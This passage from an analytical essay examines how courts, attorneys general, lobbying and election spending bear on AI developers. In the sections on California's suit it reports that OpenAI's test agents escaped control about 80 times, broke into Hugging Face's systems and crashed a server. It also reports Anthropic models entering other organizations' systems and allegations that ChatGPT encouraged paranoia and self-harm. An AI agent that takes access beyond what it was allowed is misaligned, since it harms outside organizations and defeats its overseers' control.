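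The settlement did little to change how Anthropic works. The company must destroy the pirated files, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026), but it can keep its models. It had already started buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued, and Alsup found that lawful too.

Other judges do not have to follow Alsup's fair use ruling, which Anthropic says "remains the law today". Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same district, decided a similar case in Meta's favor but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal. Some authors and publishers left the Anthropic settlement and are suing separately.

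### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California did more to change a developer's plans, without going to court. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors misuse its assets, so the law makes the state attorney general responsible for protecting them. Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.

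The two states won 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its nonprofit into a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

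The states then negotiated for several more months. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
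- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission, give up control or move either headquarters out of the state, which OpenAI had reportedly talked of leaving. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.
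- The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission.

Either party can take a dispute over these terms to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed to restructure by a deadline to secure a large investment. According to press reports, the $40 billion round led by SoftBank in March 2025 could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. A lawsuit that delayed the restructuring into January might therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion, even if the states lost.

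Some evidence suggests that the conditions matter in practice. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked twice for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The committee already had this power in 2024, so the states preserved it rather than created it. Preserving it still counts as leverage, because under OpenAI's first plan the nonprofit would have had no such role.

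The committee did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, and outsiders do not know whether anyone had told it about the earlier warning signs. Its members work part time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had added two people who sit on both boards but had not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported doubts about the safeguards from the start.

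### What became of Musk's suits

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now controls its rival xAI, tried to stop the same restructuring with a federal lawsuit he filed in August 2024. In March 2025, a judge refused to block OpenAI's plans before trial. California declined to join the lawsuit. Its attorney general's office did not see how the suit served the state's public interest, according to Mathew (2025) in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*.

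OpenAI had finished restructuring by the time Elon Musk's lawsuit against it went to trial. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion claim (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Four weeks later a judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI (Stempel, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The trial brought out information that regulators could use, including Kolter's testimony. A coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked California to revisit its agreement with OpenAI because of evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). California may have grounds to do so if OpenAI misled it, because the state's consent was conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it.

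### The states' suits over ChatGPT

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages, OpenAI's profits from the conduct and an injunction, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

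Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. They accuse the company of hurting children and of deceiving adults with ChatGPT, which they say gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model. States can normally ask for both penalties and injunctions in consumer deception cases.

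An injunction could affect ChatGPT much more than a penalty could, but it would be difficult to write. A woman who says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions has asked a court to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A judge would have to decide when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy. ChatGPT can also answer the same question differently each time, so the judge would have to decide how many failures would put OpenAI in contempt. An order to test for a particular harm and report the results would be easier to enforce.

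### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the break-in. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end what it calls a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

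The penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 incidents in which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000, about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. California courts have accepted high counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

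California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's own account of the summer partly supports this. On June 27, staff linked the agents' suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of the 80 incidents.

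OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, since Anthropic's models also got into other organizations' systems, but it does not show that OpenAI took enough care.

OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. An injunction might require much the same measures, but OpenAI could not drop them later to keep up with a competitor.

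### Generative AI in the Google search case

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine. Google spent $26.3 billion on such payments in 2021. The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. On September 2, 2025, he refused both requests.

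Generative AI was central to Mehta's reasoning, although the government had sued two years before ChatGPT existed. He thought AI companies such as OpenAI were better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades, and he called the speed and amount of investment in them astonishing. He saw the new competition this money supported as a reason for caution, which helped Google keep Chrome.

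Mehta also tried to stop Google from repeating its conduct in AI. His order bars Google from signing exclusive contracts for search or its Gemini app. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI developers, and a technical committee helps oversee this. Investors seemed relieved that the order was not harsher, and Alphabet's shares rose about 9 percent the next day.

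### The Federal Trade Commission and AI partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about partnerships between AI developers and their cloud suppliers. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had received shares of revenue, some consultation and exclusivity rights, and sensitive technical information. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

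The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for other companies to get chips and talent. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Partnerships are hard to challenge because the investor usually does not buy control. Britain's competition authority spent more than a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation. Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but the authority did not think Microsoft had gained control. A company that funds a developer without buying it can therefore get many of the benefits of a merger while avoiding a merger investigation.

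### Whether money buys delay

The slowest cases support the claim that rich companies can outlast their opponents. The Google case took almost five years to reach a ruling on remedies, and appeals will make it longer. Public nuisance cases can take even longer. Californian local governments sued makers of lead paint in 2000, won $1.15 billion in 2014, and settled for $305 million in 2019 after appeals had cut the award.

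Delay is especially valuable to a fast-growing company. When Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement, the amount exceeded its revenue for that quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, soon after a judge gave final approval, Anthropic took in that much in about eight days.

But a judge can take away much of the advantage of having more lawyers by setting an early trial date or issuing a temporary injunction. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic asked Judge Alsup to pause the authors' case while it appealed his decision to let them sue as a group. He refused and kept the December trial date, and Anthropic settled within weeks. It later took Anthropic less than a month to get a court to suspend Hegseth's order to military contractors.

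Some delays also have little to do with money. Programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code lost on appeal in September 2026, almost four years after suing. The court found they had not given enough notice of a theory about what goes into AI models, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*.

A slow case hurts the side that needs something to change. OpenAI wanted to restructure by a deadline, so delay helped the attorneys general. In California's suit over Hugging Face, OpenAI can keep testing models while the case continues. If the suit takes as long as the Google case, a ruling will come in late 2031, when the models involved will be long out of date.

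### Whether judges hesitate to disrupt large companies

Mehta's refusal to break up Google fits this claim. An earlier judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000, but an appeals court reversed the order the next year. Enforcers hesitate too. The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm it, and in March 2025 the department dropped the request, citing the risk of unintended consequences.

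Regulators have been more willing to disrupt small companies. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage start-up, delete facial recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. In principle a court could issue a similar order for a frontier model trained on stolen books, but Anthropic's settlement did not require changes to Claude.

The company's size is only part of the explanation, however. Mehta thought Google's illegal contracts had too little to do with its ownership of Chrome to justify a sale. He kept the default payments legal largely because Apple, the browser maker Mozilla and others would suffer without them. This reluctance to harm other companies could protect frontier developers even more. If a judge considered stopping sales of Claude, Anthropic's customers could describe the harm to their businesses, and so could Google, Amazon and Microsoft, to which Anthropic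 owes $276 billion.

An order about how a company tests its models would disrupt far fewer people than an order to stop selling them. Judges may therefore be more willing to grant the kind of order California wants than to break up or shut down a developer.

### Whether wealth attracts plaintiffs

The authors' lawyers received more than $101 million from the Anthropic settlement, although they had asked for $187.5 million. Few lawyers would have spent years on the case if Anthropic had been unable to pay, so the wealth that matters in Shavell's analysis also helps plaintiffs find lawyers. Suing together also got the authors around Stigler's problem of scattered interests. Hardly any author would sue alone for $3,000, but their combined claim could threaten the company.

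Organized groups now bring cases too. In November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI at once, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Claims Journal describes the Anthropic case as one of dozens that copyright owners have brought against technology companies.

These numbers do not prove that wealth is the cause. OpenAI has far more users than it had three years ago, so more people can say that ChatGPT harmed them, and the harms they allege are serious. Better-funded plaintiffs have not clearly done better. Musk's side lost twice in four weeks, although he is among the richest people in the world.

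The companies' wealth probably attracts more claims for money than for changes in conduct. Lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds earn nothing from a promise to test models more carefully, unless a court awards them separate fees. Attorneys general do not need to profit from a case, so they are better suited to seeking changes in conduct, but they have limited staff and many other companies to watch.

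### Whether insurers exclude AI claims

Some insurers exclude AI claims from their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. In July, Claims Journal reported growing interest in the exclusions. Other insurers sell special policies for AI failures, so the market is separating AI risk from ordinary risk more than it is refusing to cover it.

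The largest developers already carry most of the risk themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for AI risks, though one of its sources gave a lower figure. Even the higher figure would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims.

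Insurance exclusions should make developers somewhat more careful, because they cannot pass the cost of a lawsuit to an insurer. But insurers can also require safety measures as a condition of coverage, and uninsured developers escape that pressure. Exclusions are a greater danger for small businesses that use AI models than for developers. If an uninsured business causes harm, its victims may get nothing from it, which gives them another reason to sue the developer.

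### The rulings to watch

California's case against OpenAI is the best test of whether courts can change how companies develop AI. An injunction that sets conditions for testing dangerous models and survives an appeal would show that courts can, especially if OpenAI has to delay a valuable model to comply. If the court finds that unfair competition and nuisance laws do not cover experiments on unreleased models, legislators would have to pass new laws to cover them. A settlement would be harder to interpret, and its value would depend on whether a judge or an outside monitor could enforce it.

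The suits over ChatGPT will show whether judges are willing to regulate a product that hundreds of millions of people use. A payment like Anthropic's would probably change little by itself. An order requiring OpenAI to remove a popular feature, or to keep children from using it, would be much stronger evidence that courts can change what the companies do.

An appeals court could reject Alsup's view of fair use. Developers would then face copyright claims over the training itself, and judges would have to decide whether a company may keep a model it trained illegally. If an appeals court ordered Google to sell Chrome, that would weaken the claim that judges avoid breaking up large companies.

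A lawsuit by xAI could also limit what legislatures can require of AI companies. xAI is asking the federal appeals court for the western states to block a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. A trial judge refused to block the law, and the state argues that it serves an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois also rely on making companies publish information. If xAI wins on the ground that such requirements violate free speech, other developers could use the ruling to challenge those laws.

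## Whether the companies' money decides elections and laws

A company that can shape a bill may never have to fight the resulting law in court. AI companies and their investors spent record sums on American politics in 2025 and 2026, but most of the candidates they backed in close races lost in November 2026, and Congress has refused to override state AI laws. The companies had more success softening state bills than stopping them.

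### What the companies spend

American companies have to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government.

| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | Not in the tally |
| Alphabet | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $1.25 million |
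| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | Not in the tally | $1.97 million |

Most of the 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and the 2026 figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Amazon's figure is from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which puts Alphabet's total lower, at $13.1 million.

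The six companies with figures for 2025 spent about $79 million on federal lobbying that year. That was 1.5 percent of all federal lobbying, which came to $5.33 billion according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. Some of the companies' lobbying had little to do with AI, since Meta also lobbies on children's safety and Amazon on retail and delivery. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $2.3 billion a day on capex in the third quarter of 2026, so about 50 minutes of their capex equaled a year of lobbying by all six companies.

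The developers' lobbying is small but growing fast. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO's growth rates imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the same companies total $4.4 million. POGO may have counted outside lobbying firms' fees twice by adding those firms' reports to the companies' own, which should already include the fees.

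Election money comes from two main networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to the news site NOTUS. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups and their results.

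Meta has its own super PACs, which concentrate on state elections. Press reports in February 2026 put their budget at $65 million. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes groups on both sides of the regulation debate also spending on state elections. Tallies of spending on congressional races exclude this state spending.

In congressional races, groups that want stricter AI rules spent more than the industry side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million by Gage's count. The head of an AI safety group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is wrong about these elections, though closer to the truth about lobbying.

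Donors gave much more than the groups spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not name their donors. Some of that went to state races, issue advertising and staff, and Leading the Future had more than $20 million left after the election. The $180 million equals less than two hours of the four hyperscalers' capital spending, so the companies could afford to spend far more.

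### How the candidates fared

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, up to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
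| Florida 25th | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |
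| California 11th | Public First for Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, about $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |

Guardrails Alliance wants stricter rules, and Alliance for a Better Future is a pro-AI group that backs Republicans. Most of the sums come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The Montana figure and the higher South Carolina estimate come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). According to Gage, federal records show $3.2 million in South Carolina spending.

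Party explains the election results better than AI policy does. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer the morning after, Hashim (2026) judged that the industry's groups had failed and the safety groups had "won big". But the Democrats had their best election in decades and gained more than 40 House seats. Public First gave money to both parties for the same cause, and Gage finds that the Democrats it backed won while the Republicans mostly lost. If its money had been decisive, it should have helped the Republicans too.

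Rich donors with other goals also lost that night. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

The June primary in New York's 12th District is more informative, because only Democrats were running. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, had $19 million of support from pro-safety groups, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost, so Leading the Future got the result it wanted despite spending less, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was no friendlier to its position. He also campaigned on AI safety, and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company. Wiener, who also wrote a state AI law, California's SB 53, is going to Congress.

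AI money may even have become a liability. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in an NBC exit poll 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, and an exit poll that names an issue probably exaggerates its importance. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs were changing tactics by October because of the backlash.

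### Why win rates are weak evidence

A super PAC can get a high win rate by backing candidates who were already likely to win. Suppose it backs 80 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance and 20 who each have a 50 percent chance. It should expect 76 wins from the first group and 10 from the second, so it could advertise an 86 percent success rate even if its money changed nothing.

A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, claimed wins in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

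Leading the Future took the same approach. Its first three winners, in March, were Republicans in primaries for seats the party expected to hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Fox News described its next three picks as running in reliably Republican districts, and President Trump had already endorsed two of them, including Flint, who lost in November.

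Losses can mislead as well, because donors often spend most on an ally who is in trouble. The money then looks useless or harmful even if it won the ally a few points. Analysts also disagree about which races count as competitive. Hashim says Leading the Future entered one such race in the general election, while Gage counts three.

A better method is to compare the same candidates when they spend different amounts. The economist Steven Levitt did this in 1994 with House elections in which the same two people had run against each other more than once. He found that an extra $100,000 changed the vote by only about a third of a percentage point. Super PACs now spend much larger sums, but his result suggests that earlier researchers had attributed to money votes that good candidates would have won anyway.

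Money can still matter without changing who wins in November. A few hundred thousand dollars has more effect in a primary, where fewer people vote, and the winner of a safe seat may hold it for decades. Legislators' fear of the spending may matter more than its direct effect on races. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage came from legislators' belief that opposing them would end a career, and that the November results weakened this belief. Hashim expects the same for AI.

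The groups have also avoided making AI the subject of their ads. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network had backed both men. Voters who chose them for these reasons were not expressing a view on AI policy, though the winners may remember who helped them.

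### How state bills changed before they became law

The best-documented case of a company changing a frontier AI bill is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In a public letter that July, Anthropic asked the state to punish companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. In August, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it to limit the attorney general's power to sue companies before any harm occurred and to drop a planned new agency. Wiener's office said the amendments responded to Anthropic's suggestions. OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed the bill.

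Wiener strengthened his next bill, SB 53, and then weakened it. The first version, from early 2025, protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements for developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and, from 2030, undergo yearly independent audits. By September he had removed the audits, cut the fines and exempted smaller developers from most of the requirements. Newsom signed this version.

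New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of its text with that of California's law, according to press reports, and then agreed on a compromise when she signed the bill in December. The compromise kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and added an office to oversee developers. It removed what would have been the strictest rule in either state, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

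| Change | What companies had asked for | Evidence that the request caused it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: less enforcement before harm occurs | Anthropic asked for this | Strong, because the sponsor's office confirmed it |
| SB 53: developers may report incidents under an approved federal standard instead | OpenAI asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of its own rules | Moderate, since the law grants much less than OpenAI wanted |
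| SB 53: no audits | Business groups opposed the bill | Weak, since opposing a bill is not the same as asking for this change |
| RAISE Act: no ban on risky releases | Industry groups opposed different rules in each state | Moderate, since Hochul may also have wanted to match California |

Only the SB 1047 change can be firmly traced to one company. The other changes mostly went in the direction the industry wanted, as Stigler's theory of organized groups predicts. But the audit requirement reappeared in Illinois, where audits will start two years earlier than they would have in California. Companies have good reason to want a single federal law, because a clause they get deleted in one state may reappear in another.

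### Attempts to override the state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption, a national rule that overrides state laws. In May the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for the ban, according to press reports, while Amodei argued against it in a newspaper article. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to an analysis by Minkin for Issue One.

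On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates how united the opposition was, because several senators who had supported the ban, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it only after a compromise collapsed the night before. It was still a clear defeat for the companies. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and children's safety groups had campaigned against the ban.

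Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn but failed to attach it to the yearly defense bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. A president cannot suspend state laws by order, though Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists* calls this one a moratorium on AI regulation. California's law is still in force a year later. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* argues that the order defied voters in both Democratic and Republican states.

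The order gave a leading role to David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. He and his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, by Issue One's count. According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), executives of the firm are also directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group. These ties create a conflict of interest, but Sacks might well oppose state regulation even without them.

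The industry therefore got more from one White House office than from Congress. That fits Culpepper's argument that business does best away from public attention. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected one last push for preemption in 2026 and advised people to prepare legislation for the months after the midterms. Hashim now thinks Congress will pass a bill that is stricter than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and overrides fewer state laws. Such a bill would still need Trump's signature.

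### What research on capture has found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies try to achieve it. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others.

Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven thought the companies' prestige made officials defer to them, and seven mentioned influence over the media. These numbers measure what informed people notice rather than how often any method works. Agenda-setting is particularly hard to observe because when it succeeds,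 there is no bill to study.

In a later article, *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh apply to generative AI a standard model of lawmaking, in which policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and a favorable political moment coincide. They argue that large technology companies can now influence all three. Their argument explains how campaign money could be a minor part of the companies' power, but it is conceptual, and they do not test it against cases where the companies lost.

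Research on other industries has better tests. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. They chose at random whether the request described the people attending as donors or just as constituents. Senior officials met with attendees described as donors three to four times as often. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the difference can be attributed to the donor label, but the experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

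Evidence that money changes policy outcomes is weaker. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, followed 98 issues through Congress and federal agencies and found that the side with more money won only slightly more often. Most policies did not change. Money may therefore protect existing rules better than it creates new ones. In AI, which has few rules, that would help those who oppose new ones.

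### When companies ask for rules

In November 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

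The best argument for the plan is that no company can safely slow down alone. If Anthropic waits 90 days and its competitors do not, it loses customers and the danger remains. A law that binds every company solves this problem, and it has to come from government because competitors who agreed to delay products might break antitrust law. The burden would also fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and Anthropic would be giving more power to a government that had recently tried to cut it off from its customers.

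Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He could be right even if Amodei is sincere. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it would take 0.015 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent pace, but 1.7 percent for a competitor with $600 million in revenue. The staff who write the standards would probably come from the leading developers or hope to work for them. Officials with the power to block training could also favor companies they like. A rule that every leading company wants deserves suspicion, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

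In 2024 Anthropic asked California not to enforce safety standards before harm occurred, but in 2026 it wants the federal government to be able to stop a training run. Amodei can attribute the change to the models becoming much more dangerous, while Sacks can attribute it to Anthropic becoming a market leader with a position to protect.

The details of the plan matter more than anyone's motives. Exempting small companies addresses much of Sacks's objection about costs, but doesn't help a company just above the threshold. His objection about who writes the standards is harder to answer, and it applies equally to a light federal law drafted with the industry's help. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared weak rules more than strict ones, so blocking the plan could also be a form of regulatory capture.

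### How to tell influence from agreement

A legislator who votes as a donor wishes may have agreed with the donor all along. Campaign Legal Center writes that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for", but its evidence is mostly that spending and favorable policy occurred together. Several kinds of evidence would be more convincing:

- **Earlier positions.** If a candidate supported state AI laws in 2025, received help from Leading the Future in 2026 and voted to override those laws in 2027, influence becomes more likely than agreement.
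- **Comparable legislators.** Researchers could compare members whom a super PAC backed with members of the same party from similar districts who had said similar things about AI.
- **Drafts and meeting records.** A clause that appears in a company's letter and then in the bill suggests influence, especially if the sponsor's previous draft said the opposite. It could also mean that the company was right about a technical flaw.
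- **Costly support.** If a company keeps supporting a law after legislators remove the parts that would help it against competitors, regulatory capture becomes a less likely explanation.

A vote in 2027 on the FRONTIER Act or a stronger bill would make the first two tests possible. Before that vote, researchers would need to record the new members' statements on preemption, because afterwards a legislator can claim to have always held the donor's view.

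## Whether governments hold back because they depend on the spending

Lindblom expected officials to avoid discouraging investment even when nobody lobbies them. In November 2025 President Trump argued that AI investment had made the US economy the "hottest" in the world, and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow it, according to the news site Mugglehead. A month later he signed his order against state AI laws. But economists disagree about how much the economy depends on AI spending, and many American towns have rejected AI investment.

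### How much of America's growth comes from AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians add business investment and subtract imports. Suppose Microsoft spends $10 billion on a data center, $7 billion on foreign servers and $3 billion on American builders. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7 billion, so GDP rises by $3 billion. Estimates that ignore imports make the United States look more dependent on AI spending than it is.

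| Estimate | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve economists | Late 2025 | 0.75 percentage points of growth | 0.14 points |
| Federal Reserve economists | Early 2026 | About 1.2 points | 0.73 points |
| The bank ING | Year to mid-2026 | 44 percent of growth | 36 percent |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | About the same as imports | About zero |

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sets out the method behind the Federal Reserve figures. It adds up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Some of that software and power equipment has nothing to do with AI. The figures appear in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), which puts total growth in early 2026 at an annual rate of 2.1 percent, so AI supplied about a third of it. Knightley's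 estimate for ING, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, is also about a third.

In the third quarter, by contrast, the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, according to the official first estimate, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But AI-related imports canceled out nearly all of the contribution from computers and software in revised data, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That calculation leaves out data center construction, which employs Americans.

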